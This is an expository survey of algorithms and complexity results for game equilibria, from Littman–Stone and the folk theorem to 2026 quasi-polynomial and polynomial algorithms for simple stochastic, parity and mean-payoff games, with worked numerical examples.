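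In 2005, Michael Littman and Peter Stone turned the idea into a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player repeated games with long-run average payoffs, although finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete when the two players meet only once. The lowest payoff to which one player can hold the other is the value of a zero-sum game, so a linear program finds it. The algorithm then looks for a mixture of payoffs that gives both players more than these minimums. The players cycle through the joint actions in the proportions that produce this mixture, and each punishes the other for any deviation. In the table above, both minimums are 0, and constant cooperation is such an equilibrium.

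Christian Borgs and co-authors showed in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2010) that this advantage doesn't extend to three or more players. They reduced any game with c players to a repeated game with c + 1 players, where any approximate equilibrium gives an approximate equilibrium of the original game. Finding an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game is therefore PPAD-hard, as long as the discount factor is not extremely close to 1.

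The extra player can be an inspector. Every day the other players play the original game, and the inspector names one of them and an alternative action. The named player pays the inspector whatever that action would have gained, or receives what it would have lost, and nobody else gets anything. The inspector knows the others' strategies and can always name someone's best reply, so the inspector expects at least 0. Each other player can also expect at least 0 by choosing a best reply. The payoffs add up to 0, so in equilibrium everyone gets exactly 0. If the others were not playing an equilibrium of the original game on some day, the inspector could name a player with a better action and earn more than 0. The players therefore still have to solve the hard problem of finding an equilibrium of the original game, and threats about the future don't help them avoid it.

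This reasoning assumes that the inspector can work out everyone's strategy, and that the other players randomise independently of each other. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, dropped both assumptions. In their model the players are programs that run in polynomial time and can remember past rounds, and only deviations that such programs can carry out count. Their approximate equilibrium has three phases:

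1. The players repeat a fixed sequence of joint actions.
2. If someone departs from it, the others exchange a secret random number through their moves, using public-key encryption.
3. They use the number to coordinate their random choices and hold the offender down forever.

The offender sees every move but can't decode the number in time. Coordinated punishment is also easier to compute than independent punishment, because it is the solution to a linear program. If secure public-key encryption exists, the whole equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time. Halpern and colleagues make it subgame-perfect by shortening the punishment, so that punishing is worthwhile, and changing the encryption keys often, so that guessing a key gains a player little.

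Both theorems are correct, and the disagreement is about which deviations an equilibrium must withstand. If an equilibrium is meant to describe players with limited computing power, it does not need to withstand deviations that require breaking a code, because those players could not realistically make them. If it has to withstand every possible deviation, the hardness result applies.

### The best equilibrium of a finite tree

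In a finite tree the recursion can start at the leaves, and in some cases it can compute the set of equilibrium payoffs exactly. Littman and colleagues do this for two-player trees with perfect information and no chance nodes. Their algorithm attaches to each node the set of all payoff pairs that subgame-perfect equilibria give from that node on, whereas backward induction attaches only one pair.

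At a node with two branches, the algorithm combines the branches' sets of payoff pairs by two rules. It keeps a pair from one branch if the pair gives the player who moves at least as much as that player's worst pair in the other branch, since the players can agree to play that worst equilibrium if the mover takes the other branch. If a pair from each branch gives the mover the same amount, the algorithm also adds all mixtures of the two. In the earlier example, player 2 either ends the game at (1000, 4) or lets player 1 choose between (2, 3) and (2, 100). Player 1's node has all pairs (2, y) with y from 3 to 100. Player 2's worst pair there gives 3, which is less than 4, so the algorithm keeps (1000, 4) and finds the equilibrium that breaking ties by the larger total misses.

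Sometimes the best equilibrium requires players to randomise. In the following tree, modelled on an example by Littman and colleagues, the player to move either ends the game or passes. At the last turn, player 1 chooses between the payoffs (3, 1) and (3, 3).

| Turn | Player | Payoffs for ending the game | Equilibrium payoffs from this turn on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3, 1 | (3, y) for y from 1 to 3; (x, 2) for x from 3 to 5 |
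| 2 | 2 | 5, 2 | (x, 2) for x from 1 to 5; (1, y) and (3, y) for y from 2 to 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1, 3 | (x, 2) for x from 1 to 3; (1, y) and (3, y) for y from 2 to 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0, 2 | (x, 2) for x from 0 to 3; (3, y) for y from 2 to 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3, 1 or 3, 3 | (3, y) for y from 1 to 3 |

The largest total payoff is 7, at (5, 2), which requires player 2 to end the game at turn 2. Player 2 will do so only if passing is worth no more than 2. If player 1 would choose (3, 3) at the end, passing is worth 3 to player 2. If player 1 would choose (3, 1), player 2 would end the game at turn 4, leaving player 1 with 0. Player 1 would therefore end it at turn 3, and passing at turn 2 is again worth 3 to player 2.

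The players can reach (5, 2) in equilibrium if they randomise. Without randomising, the only equilibrium payoffs are (3, 1) and (3, 3). If player 1 tosses a coin at turn 5, the expected payoffs from that turn are (3, 2), and player 2 is indifferent at turn 4. If player 2 then tosses a coin too, the expected payoffs from turn 4 are (1.5, 2). Player 1 passes at turn 3 because 1.5 is more than 1. Player 2 then gets 2 from either choice at turn 2, and so can end the game at (5, 2).

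The sets in the table consist of points and segments parallel to the axes. In general, the sets can also include rectangles, but their sides always line up with payoffs at the endings. If the endings have n₁ different payoffs for player 1 and n₂ for player 2, a grid of about n₁ · n₂ cells can describe every set. For a tree with n nodes, the algorithm takes time proportional to n · n₁ · n₂, which is at most cubic in n. It then works down from the root to recover strategies that produce the chosen payoff.

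Littman and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,000 random deals of a two-player card game in which both hands are visible. With five cards each, a tree had about 400,000 nodes, and 52 per cent of the deals had more than one equilibrium payoff. Plain backward induction missed the largest total payoff in 41.5 per cent of the deals, and reaching that total required randomising in 11.8 per cent. The algorithm took about 11 seconds to solve a tree, compared with 2 seconds for plain backward induction.

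Chance nodes make the same task NP-hard. Littman and colleagues prove this using the knapsack problem, which is to choose objects with the largest total value without exceeding a weight limit. In their game, an object is drawn at random, and player 2 either quits, which gives both players 0, or passes the move to player 1. Player 1 then loses a small amount proportional to the object's weight and decides whether player 2 receives its value. Player 1 loses the same amount either way, so may choose either. If player 1 would refuse, player 2 gets 0 anyway and may quit. Each object is therefore either in or out, and n objects give 2ⁿ combinations. At the start, player 1 can leave the game for a payoff that corresponds to the weight limit, which rules out combinations that are too heavy. Littman and colleagues left open the complexity for trees with three or more players and no chance nodes.

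### Commitment and mediators

A player who can make a binding public commitment before the game starts may do better than in any equilibrium without that commitment. In the Stop/Go game, committing to punish would raise player 2's payoff from 1.5 to 5. Economists call the best such commitment, together with the other player's best reply, a Stackelberg equilibrium.

Backward induction no longer works, because the best commitment at one node depends on what it achieves elsewhere in the tree. Letchford and Conitzer proved in 2010 that finding the best commitment is NP-hard for two-player trees with chance nodes, even with perfect information. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2024) report in *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* that the problem remains NP-hard if a mediator may recommend a complete strategy to each player before play begins.

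The problem becomes tractable if the mediator instead reveals each recommendation only when the player reaches the node it applies to. A player who disobeys gets no further recommendations. In the knapsack game, for example, the mediator can toss a biased coin for each object to decide whether to recommend that player 2 pass and player 1 hand over the value, or that player 2 quit and player 1 refuse. Neither player gains by disobeying. The coin tosses allow any fraction of an object to go into the knapsack, and this fractional version of the problem is easy to solve by taking the objects in decreasing order of value per unit of weight until the knapsack is full.

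Zhang and colleagues give algorithms that work on the state graph instead of the tree. They illustrate the difference with a version of Nim in which two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile. A state consists of the number of matches left and whose turn it is, so a game that starts with 40 matches has at most 82 states. But there are 165,580,141 ways to play the game to the end, and each is a separate path in the tree.

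For each state and action, a curve describes the best trade-offs between the two players' future payoffs. This curve can have exponentially many corners, so storing it would take too long. The algorithms instead compute single points on the curve as needed, using binary search to find the right direction and saving results for reuse. For games of bounded length where players take turns, this finds the best commitment with a mediator exactly, in time polynomial in the size of the state graph and the number of digits in the input. Without commitment, it approximates the best equilibrium with a mediator to within ε, in time polynomial in the size of the graph and log(1/ε).

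### Is there an equilibrium that gives each player at least x?

If games can go on forever and have several players, it may be impossible to decide whether a good equilibrium exists. Ummels and Wojtczak (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, study turn-based games on finite graphs with chance vertices, where each player either wins or loses. They prove that every such game has a Nash equilibrium without randomisation if winning depends only on what happens in the long run. But no algorithm can decide, for every game, whether some Nash equilibrium lets a particular player win with probability 1. They had proved this for strategies without randomisation in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Simple Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (2009), and the 2011 article extended it to strategies with randomisation.

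A plan without randomisation can serve as an equilibrium exactly when, after every history it allows, each player expects at least as much as they could secure if all the others joined forces against them. The threat of joining forces deters deviations, as in Vieille's two-player theorem. A given plan can be checked against this condition, but there are infinitely many plans to check. Ummels and Wojtczak give a game in which every equilibrium that lets player 1 win for certain requires infinite memory. The question remains undecidable even if each player's memory must be finite, as long as its size is not limited.

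If strategies must be stationary, the question becomes decidable, because a strategy is then a finite list of probabilities and the equilibrium conditions are polynomial inequalities. Without randomisation, the problem is typically NP-complete. With randomisation, it is NP-hard and typically in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Lowering that upper bound to NP would be a breakthrough, because an algorithm for this problem can also decide whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given number, which is not known to be in NP.

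The question also becomes decidable if it covers only equilibria in which each player either wins for certain or loses for certain. For many winning conditions, Ummels and Wojtczak's algorithm then answers it in polynomial time, with no limit on the players' memory.

In his thesis *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, Léonard Brice maps how the answer depends on what the players want. His games are turn-based, and the first four rows of the table concern games without chance or randomisation:

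| What each player wants | Is there a subgame-perfect equilibrium with payoffs in given ranges? |
|---|---|
| A parity condition: the smallest number seen infinitely often is even | NP-complete |
| A high long-run average | NP-complete |
| A running balance that never falls below zero | Undecidable |
| A high discounted sum | Open |
| A high expected payoff, in games with chance | Undecidable |

Brice obtains the NP results by attaching to every vertex the least payoff its owner will accept there. At first the owners accept anything. In each round, the owners raise each demand to the highest payoff they can enforce from that vertex against opponents who try to minimize it but may use only plans that respect the current demands. The demands after one round describe the Nash equilibria, and the demands at which the process settles describe the subgame-perfect ones.

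The token game from the previous section illustrates the process. Its payoffs are (−1, 2) if player 1 keeps the token forever, (−2, 1) if player 2 does and (0, 0) if they pass it forever. In the first round, player 1 demands −1 and player 2 demands 1, which each can secure by keeping the token. Passing forever gives player 2 only 0, which is below this demand, so player 1 must eventually keep the token whenever player 2 returns it, and player 2 raises the demand to 2. Player 2 must then always return the token, so player 1 can pass it forever and demands 0. No play gives player 1 at least 0 and player 2 at least 2, which again rules out a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

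When payoffs are long-run averages, repeating these rounds may never reach the final demands. Brice proves that the final demands always have polynomially many digits, so an NP algorithm can guess and check them.

The discounted case includes the old problem of deciding whether some infinite sequence of choices between two payoffs has exactly a given discounted sum. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can always decide this. If no equilibrium has a given payoff, an algorithm can always confirm that eventually, because payoffs far down the history tree count so little that checking a deep enough finite part of the tree is sufficient. The Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti recursion has the same limitation. The set computed in each round contains V*, so a payoff that drops out is certainly not an equilibrium payoff, but there is no round at which we can confirm that a payoff on the boundary will stay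 in.

Brice finds that the question becomes decidable in games with chance when players have extreme attitudes to risk. If each player judges a plan only by its worst possible outcome, or only by its best, the question is NP-complete for games with payoffs at terminal vertices. If all players consider only the best outcome, it can be answered in polynomial time. Neither attitude requires comparing exact probabilities.

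Checking strategies that are already written down is easier, at least in games with a fixed number of stages. In *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026) describe each player's strategy as a small machine that reads the states and outputs action probabilities. The input can be very short compared with the game. A horizon of a million stages takes only 20 binary digits to write, and 50 machines with two memory states each have 2⁵⁰ joint memory states.

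Even so, checking whether the strategies are subgame-perfect is in PSPACE. By the one-deviation principle, the computer only has to test, for each combination of state, memory and stage, whether any player gains by changing one action. The tests are independent, so it can reuse the same working space for each. Checking for a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, so it provably takes exponential time in the worst case, even though a Nash equilibrium has to meet fewer conditions. A Nash equilibrium may contain bad choices at nodes that play never reaches, so testing one change at a time is not enough. The computer has to find a player's best deviation as a whole, working backwards through exponentially many combinations in which each stage depends on the next.

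## Two-player zero-sum games in which players take turns, 1992 to 2026

With several players, no algorithm can always decide whether a turn-based game with chance has an equilibrium in which a given player wins for certain. The two-player zero-sum case is decidable because every vertex has a single value, and each player has an optimal strategy that always takes the same edge from the same vertex. An algorithm can therefore search finitely many combinations of edges instead of the infinite history tree. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of vertices, and computer scientists looked for a polynomial algorithm for more than thirty years before finding one in the autumn of 2026.

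### Condon's game

Anne Condon defined the simple stochastic game in 1992. A token moves along the edges of a finite directed graph, starting from some vertex. Max chooses the next edge at some vertices, Min chooses at others, and chance chooses at the rest. The game ends if the token reaches the target, where Max wins, or the sink, where Min wins. Min also wins if play goes on forever. The value of a vertex is the probability that Max wins from there when both play optimally. In a small example, the token can move as follows:

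| Vertex | Who moves | Where the token can go |
|---|---|---|
| M | Max | J or K |
| N | Min | M or K |
| J | Chance | Target with probability 3/5, sink with probability 2/5 |
| K | Chance | Target 1/4, sink 1/4, N 1/2 |

J is worth 0.6. If Min always moves from N to K, the value k of K satisfies k = 1/4 + k/2, so k = 1/2. At M, Max prefers J to K, so M is worth 0.6 and Min is right to move from N to K instead of M. N and K are therefore worth 1/2 each.

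Condon's question is whether a given vertex is worth more than one half. It lies in both NP and coNP because one player's stationary strategy can prove either answer. For M the answer is yes, and "go to J" proves it. For K the answer is no, and Min's plan "go from N to K" proves that. To check such a proof, a linear program computes the other player's best reply. If Max goes to J, the unknowns are the values at N and K, and the program looks for the largest n with

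n ≤ 0.6, n ≤ k, and k = 1/4 + n/2.

The first two conditions express Min's freedom to choose either edge. The answer is n = 1/2.

The program can give wrong values if Min can keep the token circling forever. For example, two of Min's vertices that lead to each other satisfy all the inequalities with a value of 1, although Max never wins there. Condon's remedy gives every move a tiny chance of ending in the sink. The values are fractions whose denominators have a limited number of digits, so any value above one half exceeds it by some minimum amount, and a small enough chance of ending in the sink doesn't change which values are above it.

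If Condon's question were also NP-hard, NP and coNP would be the same class, and few computer scientists expect that.

Linear programming solves the game when only one player has choices, but not when both do. The program would have to maximise the values at Min's vertices and minimise them at Max's vertices, subject to inequalities, and nobody has found a single linear objective that does both. In *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Programming*, Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra translate these games into semidefinite programs, a more general kind of optimisation problem in which the unknowns form a matrix.

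### Three related games

Several games that seem different from Condon's can be converted into them. One is the parity game, which involves no chance. Every vertex carries a whole number, and player Even wins if the largest number that appears infinitely often during play is even, while player Odd wins otherwise. Brice's version uses the smallest number instead, which does not change the difficulty. Engineers use parity games to check whether a system meets its specification.

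A mean-payoff game has a payoff on every edge, and Max wants a high long-run average. Replacing each number p in a parity game with n vertices by the payoff (−n)ᵖ turns it into a mean-payoff game. If both players always take the same edge from each vertex, play ends in a cycle of at most n vertices. If p is the largest number on the cycle, the smaller numbers contribute at most (n − 1) · nᵖ⁻¹ in absolute value, which is less than nᵖ. The average is therefore positive exactly when p is even.

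A mean-payoff game without chance can be solved as a discounted game if the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. For a game with n states and whole-number payoffs of at most R in absolute value, 1 − γ = 1/(4n³R) is small enough. The value of the mean-payoff game is the average payoff over some cycle, so it is a fraction with denominator at most n. Two different such fractions differ by at least 1/n². With this γ, the discounted value multiplied by 1 − γ is within 1/(2n²) of the mean-payoff value, which is close enough to identify it.

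A discounted game can be turned into one of Condon's games by rescaling the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and putting a random vertex on each edge. If the edge pays r, the token continues with probability γ, jumps to the target with probability (1 − γ)r and jumps to the sink with probability (1 − γ)(1 − r). The probability of reaching the target is then (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …), which is the discounted payoff multiplied by 1 − γ. Zwick and Paterson's *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs* gave a polynomial reduction from mean-payoff games to Condon's games. A fast algorithm for Condon's games would therefore solve all the others.

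The translation also works in the other direction if the mean-payoff game may contain chance. The target gets an edge back to itself with payoff 1, and every other edge has payoff 0. The long-run average is then 1 if Max reaches the target and 0 otherwise.

Gurvich and Miltersen (2008) proved that stochastic mean-payoff games with small payoffs and simple probabilities are as hard as those whose payoffs and probabilities have many digits, and that both versions are as hard as Condon's games. One reason is that a few coin flips can replace such long numbers. For example, thirty fair coins all land heads with probability 2⁻³⁰. A pseudo-polynomial algorithm, whose running time can grow in proportion to the payoffs, would therefore lead to a polynomial one. Zwick and Paterson had a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games without chance.

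### Strategy iteration

The classical algorithm for these games improves one player's strategy until no improvement remains. Consider a discounted game with γ = 1/2, in which Min pays Max the following amounts:

| Vertex | Who moves | Choices and payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| A | Max | Stay at A: 5. Go to B: 4 |
| B | Min | Go to A: 10. Go to C: 10 |
| C | Max | Stay at C: 0. Go to A: 15 |

Each round has three steps:

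1. Fix Max's strategy and compute Min's best reply, which gives a payoff for every vertex.
2. At each of Max's vertices, compare the edges. An edge is worth its payoff plus γ times the number at the vertex it leads to.
3. Switch to the best edge wherever it is worth more than the current number. If there is no such edge, stop.

Starting with "stay" at both of Max's vertices, the algorithm goes through three rounds:

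| Round | Max's strategy | Min's reply | A | B | C | Better edge for Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay at A, stay at C | To C | 10 | 10 | 0 | C to A, worth 20 |
| 2 | Stay at A, C to A | To A | 10 | 15 | 20 | A to B, worth 11.5 |
| 3 | A to B, C to A | To A | 12 | 16 | 21 | None |

In round 1, going from A to B is worth 4 + 5 = 9, less than the 10 Max gets by staying. The switch at C raises the value of C, so Min prefers to go to A. This raises the value of B to 15, and going from A to B is then better for Max than staying.

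The values at the vertices never fall from one round to the next. Let v be the values in some round, and suppose player Max uses the new strategy for one stage and then receives γ times v. Because of how the algorithm chose the edges, Max gets at least v at every vertex. Repeating this step never lowers the values, and they converge to what Max earns with the new strategy. The algorithm never returns to an earlier strategy, so it stops. When it does, no edge improves on v, so v solves Shapley's equation.

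Each round also improves the values at least as much as one round of value iteration, because the new strategy is the best one for a single stage. Each round therefore multiplies the largest shortfall from the true values by at most γ.

Thomas Hansen, Peter Bro Miltersen and Uri Zwick proved in 2013 that this makes strategy iteration strongly polynomial for any fixed γ, which Yinyu Ye had shown for one player in 2011. A short argument shows why the bound does not depend on the size of the payoffs. The loss of an edge is what Max gives up by taking it once when both players otherwise play optimally. With the true values 12, 16 and 21, staying at C has a loss of 21 − 10.5 = 10.5, and staying at A has a loss of 12 − 11 = 1.

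Suppose D is the largest loss among the edges in Max's current strategy. Max loses at most D at each stage, so the total shortfall is at most D/(1 − γ). After k more rounds, the shortfall is at most γᵏD/(1 − γ). But a strategy that uses an edge with loss D falls short by at least D at that edge's starting vertex, because Min can play optimally. Once γᵏ is less than 1 − γ, Max's strategy can never use that edge again.

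Every block of k rounds thus eliminates at least one edge for good, so a graph with m edges needs at most m blocks. A block has two rounds for γ = 1/2, 22 for γ = 0.9, and about 14 million for γ = 0.999999, regardless of the size of the payoffs. Each round also requires Min's best reply, which strategy iteration computes in the same way.

Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, report a 2026 proof by other researchers that this method can take a number of rounds exponential in the number of states when the discount factor γ is part of the input, even with one player and no chance. Switching one edge at a time does not help in general either. *Simple Strategy-Iteration with Dantzig's Rule is not Strongly Polynomial* (2026) shows that Dantzig's rule, which always switches the edge with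 the largest immediate gain, is not strongly polynomial on two-player games without chance.

Yet strategy iteration works very well in practice. Asadi and colleagues explain this for games without chance. They let an adversary choose the graph, the discount factor and payoffs between −1 and 1, then add a little random noise to every payoff. They run strategy iteration with discount factors 1 − e⁻¹, 1 − e⁻², 1 − e⁻³ and so on, which approach 1. The expected running time is polynomial in the size of the graph and in two numbers that describe how concentrated and how spread out the noise is. The noise helps by making near-ties between edges, which slow the algorithm, less likely.

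In this model the noise is part of the input, so an algorithm cannot replace an unlucky draw as it could with its own random numbers. A bound on the expected running time is therefore a stronger guarantee here than one that holds with high probability. A similar theorem from 2011 turned out to be wrong, and its authors retracted it. Loff and Skomra proved the new result independently of Asadi and colleagues. The result does not extend to games with chance, because strategy iteration can take more than polynomial time on them even with noise and a single player.

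### Parity games in quasi-polynomial time

Parity games were the first of these families known to have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, which Cristian Calude, Sanjay Jain, Bakhadyr Khoussainov, Wei Li and Frank Stephan published in 2017. The algorithm keeps only a very small, compressed record of the history of play.

A referee watching the game could declare Even the winner after finitely many moves, as soon as the token completes a cycle whose largest number is even. If Even can win and plays optimally, every cycle has this property, and if Odd can win and plays optimally, none does. But a referee who remembers every visited vertex needs up to 2ⁿ memory states just to record which vertices have occurred.

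The referee can instead look for a chain of moments in which the largest number between each moment and the next is even. If a chain has more than n moments, the token must have been at the same vertex at two of them. The largest number between those two moments is also even, so the token has completed an even cycle.

Chains can merge, like carrying in binary addition, so two consecutive chains of length 4 make one of length 8. The referee only needs one entry for each power of two. Each entry is either blank or the largest number seen since a chain of that length ended. With 1,000 vertices and ten different numbers, there are 11 entries with 11 possibilities each, or about 285 billion possible memories, instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. In general, the number of memories is roughly d raised to the power log n, where d is the number of different numbers and n is the number of vertices.

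The algorithm then builds a larger graph in which each vertex pairs a vertex of the game with a memory state. Even wins the parity game exactly when Even can force the referee to declare a win on this graph. Kalmár answered the same kind of question for chess. An algorithm can find the winning positions by working backwards from those where the referee declares a win.

Many other quasi-polynomial algorithms followed. The overview *Parity games, the quasipolynomial era* explains that machines like the referee are equivalent to universal trees. An ordered tree is universal for a given size and height if every ordered tree of that size and height fits inside it. The size of even the smallest universal trees grows faster than any polynomial, so no algorithm that relies on them can run in polynomial time.

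### Games with few random vertices

Some algorithms are fast on graphs with a special shape. *Faster Algorithm for Turn-based Stochastic Games with Bounded Treewidth*, by Chatterjee, Meggendorfer and colleagues, gives one for graphs that are close to trees. Other algorithms work on any graph but become slow if it has many random vertices.

Hugo Gimbert and Florian Horn's algorithm tries every ranking of the random vertices by value. Between random vertices, the players alone control the token, so Max steers it to the highest-ranked random vertex that Min can't prevent it from reaching. A ranking therefore determines both players' strategies. The algorithm then solves linear equations for the values under these strategies and checks whether they agree with the ranking.

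In the example with vertices M, N, J and K, the random vertices J and K can be ranked in two ways. If K ranks above J, Max moves from M to K and the equations give K a value of 1/2, which contradicts the ranking because J is worth 0.6. If J ranks above K, Max moves to J, Min moves to K, and the resulting values agree with the ranking. With k random vertices there are k! rankings, so the method runs in polynomial time for any fixed k.

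For games in which the only random vertices are fair coins, Rasmus Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen reduced the running time to order k2ᵏ(k log k + n). Ignoring constant factors, a game with ten coins and 1,000 vertices takes about ten million steps, compared with more than three billion for trying all 10! rankings of the coins at 1,000 steps each. David Auger, Pierre Coucheney and Yann Strozecki gave a randomised algorithm for arbitrary probabilities, with an expected running time of 2 to the power O(k) times a polynomial.

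These results concern games about reaching a target. Games with long-run average payoffs are harder, because the payoffs can be large. *A Pseudo-Polynomial Algorithm for Mean Payoff Stochastic Games with Perfect Information* (Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2015) solves games with few random vertices, but the bound on its running time grows in proportion to the largest payoff. With the number of random vertices fixed, multiplying every payoff by a million makes the bound about a million times larger, although it adds only six digits to each number.

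### Finding values from directions

For games with any number of random vertices, progress came from treating Shapley's equation as a fixed-point problem, without reference to the game. After Condon's remedy for endless play, the Shapley operator T is a contraction, and its fixed point is the list of values v. Value iteration finds v slowly when the chance of stopping at each move is tiny, because T may then move a guess only slightly. But the direction of the move can still be useful.

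Suppose a guess x has its largest error, e, at vertex s. Since T shrinks distances, (Tx)(s) is within γe of the true value, so T moves the guess at s towards it. At other vertices, T can move the guess away from the true value. In the three-vertex game with values 12, 16 and 21, T turns the guess (13, 20, 22) into (14, 16.5, 21.5). The largest error is at B, where T correctly lowers the guess from 20 towards 16. At A, T raises the guess from 13 to 14, although the true value is 12.

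An algorithm that receives only the directions is not told which of them are reliable. Xi Chen, Yuhao Li and Mihalis Yannakakis found that relatively few evaluations of T give enough information to locate the fixed point, but their method took exponential time to choose which points to evaluate.

Until 2026, faster methods depended on random choices. Halman used them in *Strongly subexponential algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games* to solve Condon's games in subexponential time, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than the size of the graph, typically like its square root. In 2026, Feodorov and Haslebacher obtained a subexponential bound without randomness. Chen, Li and Yannakakis then reached the same running time in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026), with a simpler method that splits the vertices into groups and combines the solutions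 of the smaller problems.

In October 2026, Soleymani and Farina's *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* reduced the running time to quasi-polynomial. The algorithm starts with a cube that contains the fixed point, with one dimension per vertex of the game. In each round it cuts an eighth of the cube's width from either the bottom or the top of every dimension. Either cut is safe if the true value lies in the middle three-quarters of its range, so the algorithm needs to choose correctly only when the value is near an end. Starting from a width of 1, the cube is narrower than a millionth after 104 rounds, however close γ is to 1.

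To choose the cuts, the algorithm separates the current box's narrow dimensions from its wide ones. It holds one group at the centre of the box and solves the smaller fixed-point problem for the other, then swaps the groups. Combining the two solutions gives directions that are reliable only when a value is extremely close to an end. The algorithm therefore repeats this for many boxes and takes a majority vote, using boosting, a machine learning technique. Each level of the recursion halves the number of dimensions, so there are about log d levels for d vertices.

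The exponent in their running time is of order (log d)², compared with √d · log d for Feodorov and Haslebacher. Ignoring constant factors, these are about 177 and 1,329 for 10,000 vertices. The method works for every operator that never increases the largest difference between two guesses, so it also approximates the values of Shapley's games with simultaneous moves.

OpenAI reached quasi-polynomial time independently. It published 722 manuscripts on the night of 6 October, according to *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026). The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) attributes them to an unreleased internal model and lists quasi-polynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. One of the preprints, dated 5 October, covers stochastic mean-payoff games, the most general turn-based games in this section.

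As Lu and colleagues describe it, the algorithm takes a graph with whole-number payoffs and rational probabilities, all written in digits, and finds every vertex with a value of at least zero. If L is the length of the input, this takes at most 2 to the power O((log L)²) steps, which is L to the power O(log L). The algorithm can also be used to compute the values themselves. Subtracting a number x from every payoff lowers every value by x, so the algorithm can test whether a value is at least x, and repeatedly halving the range of possible values narrows it down. Soleymani and Farina point out that OpenAI's algorithms use a property of games that Soleymani and Farina's algorithm does not need, namely that raising a guess never lowers the result of T.

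### Linear programming and the polynomial algorithm

On 24 November, OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations does not grow with the number of digits in the input. Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method had shown decades earlier that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, but the number of operations in that method does grow with the number of digits, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

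This settles the one-player case for every discount factor, since a linear program solves any discounted Markov decision process. It also gives a strongly polynomial way to check one player's strategy in a discounted game, by computing the other player's best reply to it.

OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on the same day. Linear programs describe many-sided solids, and the simplex method walks along their edges from corner to corner. The conjecture was that there is always a walk whose length is bounded by a polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. Because it is false, no rule for choosing the next edge can guarantee that this form of the method takes a polynomial number of steps on every linear program.

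The linear programming preprint contains a search method that also solves the problem of untrustworthy directions. Lu and colleagues' adaptation maintains a very large pool of weighted guesses, each about the true values at up to five vertices. In each round, the search picks a point where the weighted guesses balance, observes directions, and shifts weight towards the guesses that agree with them.

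Whenever the search is far from the fixed point, correct guesses gain weight on average, while the total weight never increases. If the search kept missing, the correct guesses would eventually outweigh the whole pool, which is impossible. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the pool's size, and therefore with the number of digits in the numbers rather than their size. The pool is too large to write down, so the computer groups guesses of equal weight and stores only the groups, which are few enough to manage.

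Lu and colleagues prove that this method finds an approximate fixed point in time polynomial in the number of vertices and the number of correct digits required. The theorem covers every operator that never increases the largest difference between two guesses. Soleymani and Farina had pointed out in October that such a result would make Condon's games solvable in polynomial time. The values of these games are fractions of limited length, so a polynomial number of digits identifies them exactly. Together, the two papers give a polynomial algorithm for Condon's games and, through the reductions, for parity, mean-payoff and discounted games, with or without chance.

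Kalai (2026) reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* on 28 November that there is a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an optimal strategy in a zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information. He listed this result beside OpenAI's two results on linear programming.

Lu and colleagues' version of the search has a bound on operator evaluations proportional to d⁶⁰ times a logarithm. For three vertices, 3⁶⁰ is about 4 × 10²⁸, whereas strategy iteration solved the three-vertex game above in three rounds.

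### Removing random vertices one at a time

A polynomial algorithm may still need more arithmetic operations when the payoffs have more digits. Lu and colleagues remove this dependence for games with a fixed number of random vertices. Their algorithm accepts arbitrary real payoffs and probabilities and returns exact values and optimal strategies.

It starts with discounted games without chance and keeps a strategy for each player. Max's strategy guarantees at least L(s) from each vertex s, and Min's strategy holds Max to at most U(s). The value of s lies between L(s) and U(s), and each round at least halves W, the largest gap between them over all vertices.

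In the three-vertex game, suppose Max stays at A and C, and Min goes from B to A. Max's guarantees are (10, 10, 0), Min's are (12, 16, 21), and the largest gap is 21, at C. The algorithm takes the midpoints y = (11, 13, 10.5) and looks for a correction u(s) at each vertex, between −W/4 and W/4. The corrections must satisfy

u(s) = best of [r + γ · y(s′) − y(s) + u(s′)],

where the best edge is the highest for Max and the lowest for Min, and any result outside the allowed range moves to its nearest end. Here the solution is u = (4.75, 5.25, 5.25). The best edges for Max are A to B and C to A, so the algorithm switches both. This is already the optimal strategy, and the gap drops from 21 to 0 in one round.

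The discount factor multiplies the midpoints but not the corrections, and the search method finds the corrections just as easily when γ is close to 1. Halving alone would still take longer for larger payoffs. But every possible gap is a sum of numbers from a limited list, each multiplied by a small whole number. If the payoffs are around 1 and around a billion, for example, the possible gaps fall into a few ranges of sizes with none in between, so a gap that leaves one range must skip to another. The number of rounds therefore depends on the number of ranges and not on the distance between them.

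To add a random vertex, the algorithm replaces it with an ending of unknown value X and solves the rest of the game with X as a symbol. In the example with J and K, K is replaced this way and J is an ending worth 0.6. At M, Max has to compare 0.6 with X. To find out which is larger, the algorithm temporarily gives K the value 0.6 and solves the remaining game, which makes N worth 0.6 too. Computing K's value from its own edges then gives 1/4 + 1/2 · 0.6 = 0.55. This is less than 0.6, so the true X must be below 0.6.

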